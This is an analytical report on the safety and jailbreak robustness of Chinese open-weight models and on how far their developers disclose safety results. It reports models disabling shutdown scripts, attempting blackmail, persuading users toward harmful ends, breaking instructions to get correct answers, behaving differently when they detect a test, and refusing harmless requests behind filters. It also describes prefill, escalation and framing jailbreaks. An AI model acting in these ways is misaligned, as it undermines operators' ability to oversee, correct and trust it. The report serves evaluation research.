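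In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as those built on leading American models. GLM-5.2 no longer showed that gap on public attacks, but it was still weaker against tailored ones. When CAISI used an automated system to write and test new attacks one after another, GLM-5.2 followed the planted instructions sooner than the closed American models did. That comparison covers only one attacker goal and one place to hide the instructions, so the size of the remaining gap is uncertain.

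The improvement is specific to Z.AI rather than common among Chinese developers. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably more robust than the other open-weight models it tested, including DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

### Hacking without a stated motive

GLM-5.2 refused most requests for malicious hacking help but never refused to work on exploits. The wording of the prompts explains much of the difference. Each of CAISI's 30 malicious requests stated a harmful or unauthorised purpose. The exploit tasks came from ExploitBench, a public benchmark by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, and had no overtly malicious framing. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can.

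CAISI counted how many messages each model completed before it refused or a filter stopped it. Ten tasks is a small sample, but if GLM-5.2 normally refused one task in four, it would have had only about a 6% chance of getting through all ten without a refusal.

According to The Next Web, which cites a TechCrunch report, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

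Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that users of hacking forums said they got hacking help from GLM-5.2 with very basic jailbreaks, such as claiming a defensive purpose. These posts are weak evidence. They also appear to contradict CAISI's finding that the model resisted public jailbreaks, but CAISI's requests stated a malicious purpose, while the forum users hid theirs. GLM-5.2's refusals seem to depend heavily on whether users admit to bad intentions, which attackers have no reason to do.

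It is debatable how much of this is a failure. Security professionals write exploits to test their own systems, and a model that refuses to write any is of little use for defence. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated, pointing out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. GLM-5.2 helps defenders with requests that Claude refuses, but Anthropic can lift Claude's refusals for customers it has checked, while Z.AI can't check who has downloaded its weights.

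Moonshot's Kimi K3 behaved similarly. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint study by British and American government testers (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. Moonshot had released K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The testers first published their results on July 23, so they had probably used a hosted version. If Moonshot's filter was active on that version, it did not prevent the work either.

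The joint assessment also shows what an attacker would have got:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit development, score | 24% | 32% | – |
| Exploits that let the attacker run any code | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Simulated attack on a company network, average steps out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

In one of its ten attempts, K3 completed the whole network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. A real company would be a harder target, because the simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate route to the goal, and K3 started with access to it. Still, K3 could attack a small, badly defended network by itself, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

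The testers wanted to measure ability, so they used versions of the American models with the service filters switched off. The table therefore compares hacking skill, not safeguards. A criminal using the public versions would have faced those filters.

### Biology and the host's filter

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often, and in more detail, than the American ones. CAISI measured only whether the models complied and how much relevant detail they gave, not whether the answers were correct.

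Filters could account for much of this gap. As in 2025, CAISI ran the Chinese weights without filters. It tested the American models with their developers' safeguards on, including classifiers for particular subjects.

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) shows how much a Chinese host's filter can change the results. It tested the model in two set-ups. The first used Moonshot's own hosting, with its filter active and the model's reasoning on. The second ran the official weights on servers of the hosting company Together, with no filter and reasoning off.

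| Test of Kimi K3 | Moonshot's hosting | Weights without a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 70% | 4% |
| Unsafe requests refused | 98% | 86.5% |
| Attempts to persuade users toward clearly harmful ends | 0% | 58% |
| Blackmail in a fictional office scenario | 4% | 22–26% |

Judged by the left-hand column alone, K3 looks extremely cautious and almost useless for borderline questions. In the right-hand column, it seldom refuses harmless requests and answers about one unsafe request in seven. The harmless requests in this test are designed to resemble dangerous ones, so the 70% would not apply to ordinary use.

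The set-ups also differed in reasoning, and turning reasoning on had made Kimi K2.5 much harder to jailbreak in an earlier test. Agarwal attributes the refusals of harmless requests to the filter because most of those requests returned an empty answer, a sign that something blocked them before or after the model ran. The causes of the changes in persuasion and blackmail are harder to separate.

The filter's effect was largest in biology. Moonshot's service returned nothing for 93% of the questions in a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. When Agarwal gave the same test to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's service blocked 757 of the 1,273 questions, or 59%. If CAISI had tested Chinese models through services like Moonshot's, it might have found a much smaller gap in biology, or none. But anybody can run the weights without Moonshot's filter. Blocking so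 many exam questions also isn't a sign of a good filter, since students and researchers ask such questions too.

Agarwal also used the StrongREJECT benchmark, where a lower score means less useful help with harmful requests. K3 scored 0.048, close to GPT-4o's 0.053, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.032 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.203. V4 Pro had the safest score of the four, though FAR.AI had bypassed its safeguards almost every time three months earlier. Agarwal tested one item for each of the benchmark's 313 requests and used no attack that adapted to the model. The scores are therefore good evidence that K3 and V4 Pro refuse harmful requests in a familiar form, but very little evidence of how well they resist a determined attacker.

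One researcher conducted the audit and published the logs. The refusal-test figures in its list of test runs differ from those in the main results, without explanation, so the exact percentages in the table deserve some caution. The discrepancy is too small to account for the contrast between the two set-ups.

### Models that recognise tests

Refusal scores are a reliable guide to how a model behaves in use only if it behaves the same way in tests. In June 2026, Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, questioned whether this is true of Chinese models. It used an Anthropic test that places models in fictional scenarios where their goals or continued operation are threatened, and measured how often they recognised that they were being tested.

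In *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Constantin (2026) reported test recognition scores of 60% for Kimi K2.6, 39% for GLM-5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. American models were at least as good at recognizing tests. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported a score of nearly 80% for Claude 4.5 Opus and wrote that Chinese models had risen from near zero within a few months. Clement Neo, the laboratory's founder, warned that developers' own tests might therefore not reflect how a model acts after release.

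The possible effect on a refusal score is easy to work out. If a model recognises a share a of the test requests, then:

measured refusal rate = a × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose a model refuses 90% of the harmful requests in a test, but recognises 60% of all the requests as test items and refuses every one of those. It must then refuse (0.90 − 0.60) / 0.40, or 75%, of the rest. In real use, it would therefore answer 25% of harmful requests rather than 10%. If it recognised only 17% of the requests as test items, it would refuse 88% in real use, close to the 90% measured in the test.

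This is a worst case, and nobody has shown that it happens with refusals. Neo Research used long stories about AI systems under threat, which may be much easier to recognise as tests than a short request for malware. The reason to refuse a plainly harmful request is also the same whether or not the model detects signs of a test. Constantin describes the models as changing their behaviour when they detect a test, whereas Chow treats this mostly as a future danger.

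Agarwal's audit supports the more cautious reading, because K3's recognition of a test was a poor guide to its behaviour. In the set-up without a filter, K3's output mentioned the test in 91% of the blackmail scenarios, but K3 still attempted blackmail in about a quarter of them. In a scenario about leaking information, its output mentioned the test only 36% of the time, and it never leaked anything.

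K3 identified the scenario as a test in all 100 answers that Agarwal read by hand, naming the type of test in 42 and Anthropic in 53. Its training data presumably included descriptions of the test. CAISI keeps its malicious requests private, which should make them harder to recognise by name, though K3 could still guess from their style that they are part of a test.

Test recognition casts more doubt on good results than on bad ones. If V4 Pro behaves better when it suspects a test, FAR.AI's 98–100% success rate against it still shows a real failure, and the true rate can hardly be worse. Recognition could, however, make GLM-5.2's compliance with malicious requests look lower than it is. It could also inflate the strong scores of Claude, which recognised Neo Research's scenarios more often than the Chinese models did, so there is no reason to discount only the Chinese results.

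### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back its weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI said they knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists three layers of protection: software that screens risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Of these, only the training is included in the released weights.

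During the two-week delay before the weights were released, Z.AI asked selected security partners to evaluate the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. This gave defenders a short head start, but attackers could also use the weights once they were out. OpenAI and Anthropic instead have an ongoing requirement that organisations register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws.

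In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. They conclude that Z.AI released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards".

Anthropic competes with Z.AI and sells the models that did better, so its choice of test deserves scrutiny. The Claude models had any protection Anthropic adds to its service, which downloaded models lack. Claude also resisted attacks that worked on GLM-5.3, but this doesn't show how it would fare against attacks designed for it. Neither limitation changes GLM-5.3's own result. Even at the lower end of the range, simple techniques worked nearly two-thirds of the time.

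Only two months earlier, CAISI had found GLM-5.2 moderately robust to public jailbreaks. The attacks and tasks differed, so the later result does not prove that Z.AI's safeguards got worse. Both results are consistent with a model that refuses obviously malicious requests but complies when an attacker makes some effort to disguise them.

In October, the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could carry out multi-stage attacks and, in separate evaluations, that it broke its instructions to get correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Breaking instructions is a different fault from helping a criminal, but it is a reason for operators not to rely on written rules alone to restrain the model.

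Moonshot tried to limit its model's hacking ability itself. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had removed hacking-related data from the model's training text and reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping general coding skills. Deccan Chronicle's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the company did not want its open weights to advance the frontier of hacking capability. A jailbreak can't bring back knowledge that a model never learned, so this protection should withstand jailbreaks better than refusals do. But general coding skill is useful for hacking too, and Moonshot's statement does not establish how much hacking ability the model lost.

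In November, FAR.AI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro's refusals (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*). The model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests when the researchers started its answer with the same short text each time. Prefill attacks like this one also work on other developers' open-weight models, so the weakness isn't unique to Moonshot's. A host can prevent them by not letting customers write the start of an answer.

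## What DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot disclose about safety, 2025 to late 2026

Outsiders can test whether a model refuses requests, but they rely on its developer to explain what safety training it received. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot publish long technical reports about their models, which mostly cover efficiency and ability. DeepSeek did not publish a detailed account of R1's safety until eight months after releasing the model, and its V4 report has no safety section. Moonshot described safety training and adversarial testing for Kimi K2. Alibaba has published more about its guard model, Qwen3Guard, than about how it trains its main models to refuse.

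### How DeepSeek trained R1 to refuse

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). DeepSeek published its safety report on the model in September, with the version of the R1 paper in *Nature*. The report uses benchmark scores that DeepSeek recorded in April 2025, so DeepSeek must have finished it after the release.

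Safety was a small part of R1's training. Before the last round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek trained the model on about 800,000 example answers, three-quarters of them in mathematics and code. DeepSeek's breakdown of these examples has no separate category for safety.

The safety training that DeepSeek describes came in that last round. DeepSeek had collected 106,000 prompts with answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under its guidelines, and used them to train a safety reward model. This model learned to score each answer by itself, whereas Meta's reward model for Llama 2 had learned from pairs of answers which one was safer. When every answer to a request is bad, such as two bomb recipes, a model trained on pairs learns which is less dangerous, while one trained on single answers should give both a low score.

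During reinforcement learning, R1 received a reward with four parts:

reward = rule-based score + reward-model score + format score + language score

The rule-based score covered problems that software can check, such as mathematics. The format score rewarded answers that followed the layout DeepSeek wanted, and the language score discouraged R1 from mixing languages. The reward-model score covered everything else. DeepSeek sorted those prompts into 66,000 helpfulness questions and 12,000 safety questions, and used a separate reward model for each set.

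The last round had 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the two reward models, including the one for safety, only in the final 400. It limited their use because it had found that longer training against them could lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score higher without getting better at the task.

DeepSeek applied the safety reward to R1's whole response, including the visible reasoning, but applied the helpfulness reward only to the final answer. OpenAI later chose not to reward or penalize the reasoning text when training gpt-oss. DeepSeek's approach did not make R1's reasoning safe. Without a filter, R1's safety score on HarmBench was 23 points lower when the grader could see the reasoning.

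### What the R1 safety report covers

DeepSeek's own test questions range from terrorism and cybercrime to academic honesty and marital fidelity. Each of the 28 categories has the same number of questions, so each milder subject counts as much as terrorism toward a model's overall score.

DeepSeek concludes that R1's weights have a "moderate" level of safety, comparable to that of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The results on plain questions support this, but under jailbreaks R1's weights gave unsafe answers nearly three times as often as GPT-4o.

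DeepSeek also replaced HarmBench's usual grader, which it found unreliable, with GPT-4o. This may well have made the grading more accurate, but it means DeepSeek's scores are not directly comparable with other teams' HarmBench results.

DeepSeek acknowledges in the paper that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, and that its stronger reasoning could make those plans more workable. It also warns that further training could undo the model's protections. The safety report covers only the filter, public benchmarks, DeepSeek's own questions, other languages and jailbreaks. It includes no tests of a version of R1 with its refusals trained away, and no measurements of how much R1 could help an attacker with biology or hacking. OpenAI tested such a version of gpt-oss.

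### DeepSeek V3.2 and V4

DeepSeek did not maintain even this late disclosure. According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, the documentation released with V3.2 in December 2025 mentioned no pre-release safety tests, though the article notes that DeepSeek may have run tests and kept the results private. The conclusion of *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists three limitations compared with leading closed models, none of which concerns safety: narrower knowledge, longer answers for the same quality, and weaker performance on complex tasks.

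On a risk index run by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, DeepSeek's V3.2 did poorly in every area except harmful actions in text-based games, where it did moderately well. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released at about the same time, ranked third-safest among leading models, behind two Claude models. But AI Safety Newsletter's *Trump's preemption executive order*, which reported these results, also noted that GPT-5.2 did badly on hazardous virology questions, scoring 80 on a scale where lower is safer.

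The report on V4, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has sections on architecture, training infrastructure, benchmarks, Chinese writing, search and office work, but none on safety. DeepSeek does outline a new method of post-training. It first trains separate specialist models in subjects such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and following instructions. It then combines their skills in a single model by on-policy distillation, in which the new model writes its own answers and learns to make them more like what the specialists would have written. For each answer, training reduces the reverse KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's choices depart from a specialist's:

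divergence = Σ p_new(x) × log(p_new(x) / p_specialist(x))

Here x is a possible next token, and each p is the probability that a model gives it. If the new model gives a token a probability of 50% and the specialist gives it 5%, that token adds 0.5 × log(10), or about 1.15, to the total. Tokens that the new model is very unlikely to produce add almost nothing. A model trained this way can learn to refuse from a specialist that refuses. Safety is not among the specialist subjects that DeepSeek gives as examples, but the company may have trained a safety specialist too.

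The report's omissions matter because V4 Pro blocked every direct request from FAR.AI but failed against a recycled public jailbreak. For R1, DeepSeek at least disclosed how many safety examples it used and when it applied the safety reward. Its outline of V4's training includes neither detail.

DeepSeek's disclosure about its training data is also incomplete. DeepSeek says V3's initial training text consisted of web pages and e-books, some of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* notes that DeepSeek does not say clearly whether it crawled this material itself or took it from existing datasets. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much dangerous material the model may have learned from.

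In September 2026, DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1-Flash with a technical report and described the model as better than V4 Pro. It also announced that, from September 14, its service would send all V4 Pro requests to V4.1-Flash until a V4.1-Pro was ready. Anyone relying on a published test of V4 Pro therefore has to check which model the service is running, although downloaded copies of V4 Pro remain unchanged.

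### Alibaba's guard model and main models

Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3, from May 2025, describes four stages of post-training. The first two build reasoning skills, and the third teaches the model to answer with or without reasoning. In the fourth, Alibaba used reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, such as following instructions and producing the right format. The rewards came from fixed rules, comparisons with reference answers, and a reward model trained on human preferences. The report has no section on safety and gives no refusal or jailbreak results, though the human preferences may have favoured safe answers.

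Alibaba disclosed much more about Qwen3Guard, including how it used the guard's verdicts to train a small Qwen model to refuse. Alibaba therefore had a working method of safety training by late 2025, but the disclosure does not show that it used the method on its larger models.

The newer Qwen3.5 models had the best jailbreak scores in Deniz and colleagues' study, while Llama 3.3 failed about half of the same tests, even though Meta had described Llama 3's safety training in far more detail. A developer that publishes little about its safety training can evidently still train a model to resist jailbreaks. But without disclosure, outsiders have trouble telling whether good scores come from broad safety training or from practice on attacks like those in the test.

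Alibaba has also kept its most capable recent models closed. When it announced Qwen3-Max in September 2025, for instance, it offered the model only through its own services. Tests of open-weight Qwen models therefore don't cover Alibaba's best model, and a safety result for the closed model would be weak evidence about the weights that people can download.

### Moonshot's tests of Kimi K2

Moonshot's July 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 describes an automated method for generating safety training data. People wrote starting prompts about risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination. One model then turned these into jailbreaks, for example by adding role play or an academic setting. The target model answered, and a third model judged whether the jailbreak had worked. Training on prompts that change in response to failures should prepare a model for more attacks than a fixed list would,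 though it can still miss kinds of attack that the attacking model never generates.

Moonshot then compared K2 with DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, using Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool. It combined many types of harmful request with five approaches: plain requests, encoded text, prompt injection, automatic rewriting and gradual escalation over a conversation. People reviewed the results. Encoding had little effect on most of the models, while gradual escalation generally made them fail more often. K2 resisted automatically rewritten requests for harmful content better than the others did, but it did not lead in every test.

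Moonshot used only three prompts for each combination of request type and approach. A model that resists 80% of such attacks would pass all three about half the time (0.8^3 = 51%), so only results pooled across many request types are very informative. All the models in the comparison were Chinese, so the tables only rank K2 against domestic rivals. Moonshot acknowledged that human review made the results partly subjective. In Holistic AI's later test, K2 resisted jailbreaks less than half as often as DeepSeek V3.2.

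K2's licence is the permissive MIT licence with one change, which requires very large commercial products to display the Kimi K2 name. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash under the MIT licence. Neither licence lists banned uses. A ban on misuse could give a developer grounds to act against a company that broke it, though it would not stop a criminal who had the weights.

Information about Kimi K3's hosted service is as important as information about its weights, because most people will use the model through a host. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, or about eighteen 80GB GPUs. Yet Agarwal had to infer the role of Moonshot's own filter partly from empty answers. Moonshot disclosed more about Kimi K3.1 Pro, saying it had removed hacking-related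 data from the model's training.

### The count of 857 Chinese models

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, looked for safety results from nine Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. It reviewed 857 models they released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), citing a Reuters story, gives the totals used to calculate the table.

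| What SemiAnalysis found | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety result for that model, available by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Safety result for that model, not available by launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some disclosure, but no result matched to that model | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The first two rows total 31 models, or 3.6%. The third row is the remainder after subtracting the published figures, so its description is an inference.

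SemiAnalysis's 3.6% disclosure rate counts every release equally, whether it is a small model from 2021 or a flagship from 2026. If a company released 20 versions of a model and published safety results for only the two largest, its disclosure rate would be 10%, even if nearly all its customers used those two. The rate for major recent models could therefore be well above 3.6%.

The timing of publication is harder to justify. Fewer than a third of the models with published safety results had them by launch, when businesses were deciding whether to adopt the models and other people were downloading copies that nobody could withdraw. DeepSeek's report on R1 had the same timing problem.

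A company may also have tested a model without disclosing the results. Chinese law requires a security assessment for many public AI services, so companies have probably tested a good number of the 813 models in some form. But someone in another country choosing a model cannot use private results.

All nine companies are Chinese, so the count cannot show whether American companies do better. A comparison would require the same search across American releases, including small and specialised models that receive much less attention than a new GPT or Claude.

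### American companies' records

American companies' best documentation is far more detailed than anything DeepSeek has published about V4. On the day it released gpt-oss, OpenAI published a model card with refusal and jailbreak scores, along with a study of what an attacker could do after removing the refusals. But Amazon and Meta included no refusal scores in their announcements of Ergo and Muse Spark Open, though Meta referred readers to a model card.

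Safety claims about closed American models can also be hard to verify. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards before its release, and OpenAI then made changes to fix a weakness. OpenAI reported that outside testers it had hired confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity hacking jailbreak. But the institute could not properly test that version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public had to rely on OpenAI's word for whether the fix worked, as it does on Chinese developers' word for their unpublished tests.

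The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades companies on their safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), published in December, places Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind substantially ahead of the next five companies, which are xAI and Meta from the US and Z.AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud from China. All five had major gaps in their risk assessment disclosures, their safety frameworks and their governance, including whistleblower protection. Moonshot was in neither group.

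The three leaders are all American, so country and safety practices are related in this index. But xAI and Meta rank alongside the Chinese companies, which suggests that being American is not enough to score well. The institute also criticised Anthropic, one of the leaders, for not running a human uplift trial in its latest round of risk assessment. Such a trial measures how much a model helps people do something dangerous.

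By July 2026, American companies had published fuller safety frameworks, which set out the risks that would make them add protections or delay a model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

Grades such as the Future of Life Institute's measure companies' practices, not how well their models refuse harmful requests. On December 1, 2026, the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis introduced an index that measures refusals. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) explains that the index combines four public tests with a new one that uses common jailbreak techniques, and rewards models for answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones. A developer that discloses nothing could do well on this index and badly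 on the Future of Life Institute's. Buyers would need both, because a good refusal score does not show whether the company tested for dangerous abilities before releasing the weights.

### Testing by Chinese organisations

Chinese organisations also test domestic models, but they often publish too little to help someone choose between them. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute, runs one of the main programmes with an industry alliance. In July 2025, it released safety and security evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including two DeepSeek models. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* that CAICT's tests have found high risks, but most of the published results are anonymous, so readers can't tell which models to avoid.

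CAICT has also been selective in what it reports. Its benchmark had included topics such as whether a model seeks power or is hostile to humanity, but its update for the first quarter of 2025 gave results only for hallucination, or making things up. According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*, all 15 models tested hallucinated more than 10% of the time. These tests don't measure whether a model would help with a cyberattack.

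Other Chinese benchmarks have had trouble staying current, and an old ranking is of little use when developers replace their models every few months. In the summer of 2025, ChinAI's *Abandoned?* checked on three of them, including CAICT's and SuperCLUE-Safety, which had published its first results in September 2023. CAICT's was clearly the most regularly updated of the three.

The government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory made a broader assessment of about 20 Chinese and Western models in a report of about 100 pages. Import AI's *LLM bias; China cares about the same safety risks as us* describes the report's risks and findings as similar to those of Western researchers. The study is evidence that Chinese researchers care about more than political content, but it is not evidence of what companies publish about their own models.

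The most detailed recent assessment of a DeepSeek model came from Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation that had earlier monitored 15 developers. DeepSeek commissioned it to test an updated V4 Pro, labelled 0813. According to its report, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), DeepSeek could not review, change or veto the findings, and the two agreed a fee in advance that did not depend on the results. Concordia tested the model's abilities in hacking, biology, chemistry and manipulation, and its tendency to escape human control. It compared the model with the April version of V4 Pro, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

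Concordia found that V4 Pro had become substantially safer since April and that its dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models. But jailbreak attacks that adapted to the model lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the subject. Adding guardrails around the model raised its scores under attack by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology, but even that gain was smaller than the largest fall.

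With guardrails on, V4 Pro did at least as well as comparable open-weight models. The comparison unfairly favors DeepSeek if the other models ran without guardrails. Concordia also warns that a model with weaker dangerous capabilities is not necessarily less risky in use.

DeepSeek's payment is a reason for some caution, since an evaluator may hope for more work from the same client. Concordia has also worked with Z.AI, whose GLM-5.3 was in the comparison. But the published findings include several unfavorable to DeepSeek. For example, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40% of relevant cases when tested without guardrails, compared with 12% with them. The assessment supplies much of what was missing from DeepSeek's V4 report, but it came out in late November, more than two months after DeepSeek's service was due to stop running V4 Pro.

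Another Beijing group, Fangcun AI, tested the newer V4.1 Flash in October without funding or special access from DeepSeek. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) calls this an unusual public assessment of a Chinese model by a Chinese group. Fangcun ran 34 evaluations of how the model behaves as an agent and found it safer than earlier V4 models in several, including scenarios about blackmail and dangerous tools. When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, compared with 2% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

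These shutdown tests measure whether an agent stays under its operator's control, which is a separate question from whether it refuses to help a criminal. The drop from 39% to 2% suggests that a clear instruction prevents most of the problem in tests. However, Concordia and Fangcun both found that the models often seemed to recognise they were being tested, so the results may not carry over to ordinary use.

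Exactly which version Fangcun tested is also slightly unclear. Fangcun said it began testing through DeepSeek's public service on October 4, but DeepSeek did not release the model, labelled 1017, until October 17. Some early tests may have used a previous version of V4.1 Flash, available since September.

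## Why some models refuse less than others: the explanations tested

Cisco suggested that three methods used to train DeepSeek-R1 cheaply had weakened its safety: reinforcement learning, written-out reasoning and distillation. It did not test this explanation. In the comments, a reader asked how confident the researchers were and offered a simpler explanation, that DeepSeek had put little or no emphasis on safety.

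Later experiments support part of Cisco's suggestion. Training a model to reason often weakens its refusals, in American models as well as Chinese ones. But developers can restore much of what is lost at little expense, so a model's weak refusals usually also reflect how much its developer did to restore them afterward.

### The cost of safety training

A tight budget is a poor explanation, because refusal training costs little. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 examples of refusals. This took ten minutes on eight Nvidia H200 processors, and the share of harmful questions that got a harmful answer fell from 60.4% to 0.8%. At $4 an hour per processor, the run would cost about $5. R1 is about 20 times as large, but even a thousand times that cost would be small next to the roughly $6 million that R1 reportedly cost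 to train.

Huang and colleagues tested plain questions. Making a model resist jailbreaks costs more, because the developer has to keep finding new attacks and training against them. Meta, Google and xAI could all afford that work, yet each has released models that often failed under jailbreaks. Lack of money is therefore a poor explanation for weak refusals, but a decision to spend little on safety may explain them well.

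### Training a model to reason

Huang and colleagues also measured how reasoning training affects refusals. They compared three reasoning models that they say were built from the same Qwen model with different reasoning data. They then gave each model safety training with either short, fixed refusals or longer answers that reason about the request first. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions that got a harmful answer, and the percentage of correct answers on GPQA, a difficult science test.

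| Stage | s1.1: harmful | s1.1: GPQA | DeepSeek distilled: harmful | DeepSeek distilled: GPQA | LIMO: harmful | LIMO: GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 16.7 | 40.4 | 16.7 | 40.4 |
| After reasoning training | 60.4 | 58.6 | 50.7 | 55.6 | 29.5 | 49.5 |
| Then short refusals | 0.8 | 35.4 | 6.3 | 40.4 | 1.2 | 34.9 |
| Then reasoned refusals | 30.8 | 51.5 | 42.1 | 54.6 | 30.5 | 41.4 |

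Reasoning training made all three models more harmful, but by very different amounts. Training them on short refusals fixed this but erased the science gains from reasoning training. Training on reasoned refusals reduced accuracy less, but it also improved safety less, and did not improve it at all for LIMO.

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found the same effect in a wider group of models, including Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning and Nvidia's Nemotron. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of StrongREJECT's plain requests, while the reasoning versions did so for 60% to 95%. The researchers set a low threshold for counting an answer as harmful on a five-point scale, so some may have been only mildly harmful.

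The reasoning models could still recognise harmful requests, and when asked, they labelled 95–99% of them unsafe. But their written reasoning often invented an innocent purpose that the user had never mentioned, for instance by treating a question about stealing card details as a security test. These invented purposes appeared in 20–60% of the cases where the harmful request succeeded.

To test whether the excuses mattered, Yong and Bach took 102 cases and regenerated only the sentence containing the excuse until it no longer made one. They compared the model's internal activity after each version. The original sentences raised a measure of compliance by 3.1 and lowered a measure of perceived harm by 2.9, while the replacements barely changed either measure.

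The damage also depends on how developers teach reasoning. In supervised training, the model copies worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own, and software rewards the correct ones. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, found that supervised training raised the rate of harmful answers by 25 percentage points on average, while reinforcement learning lowered it by three. They explain this with a formula for the model that reinforcement learning would ideally produce:

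new share of a line of reasoning ∝ old share × exp(success rate / β)

A larger β holds the model closer to its starting point. If safe and unsafe lines of reasoning solve problems equally often, training favors neither and safety doesn't change. Suppose instead that they start out equally common, but the unsafe ones succeed 80% of the time and the safe ones 50%. The safe share then falls from 50% to 43% if β is 1, and to 5% if β is 0.1. Cho and colleagues used values of 0.001 or less, so their guarantee depends almost entirely on the assumption that safety and success are unrelated.

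Much of the apparent improvement in their average came from mathematics models that had weak refusals to begin with. When they started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct instead, reinforcement learning raised the rate of harmful answers from 9.9% to 15.7% on the largest set of questions, too big a change to put down to chance, though the rate hardly moved on four smaller sets. Two models trained to copy worked solutions reached 27.5% and 50.3% on the same set. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to do much less damage than copying solutions does, but it can still do some. Yong and Bach also found self-jailbreaking in models trained only with reinforcement learning.

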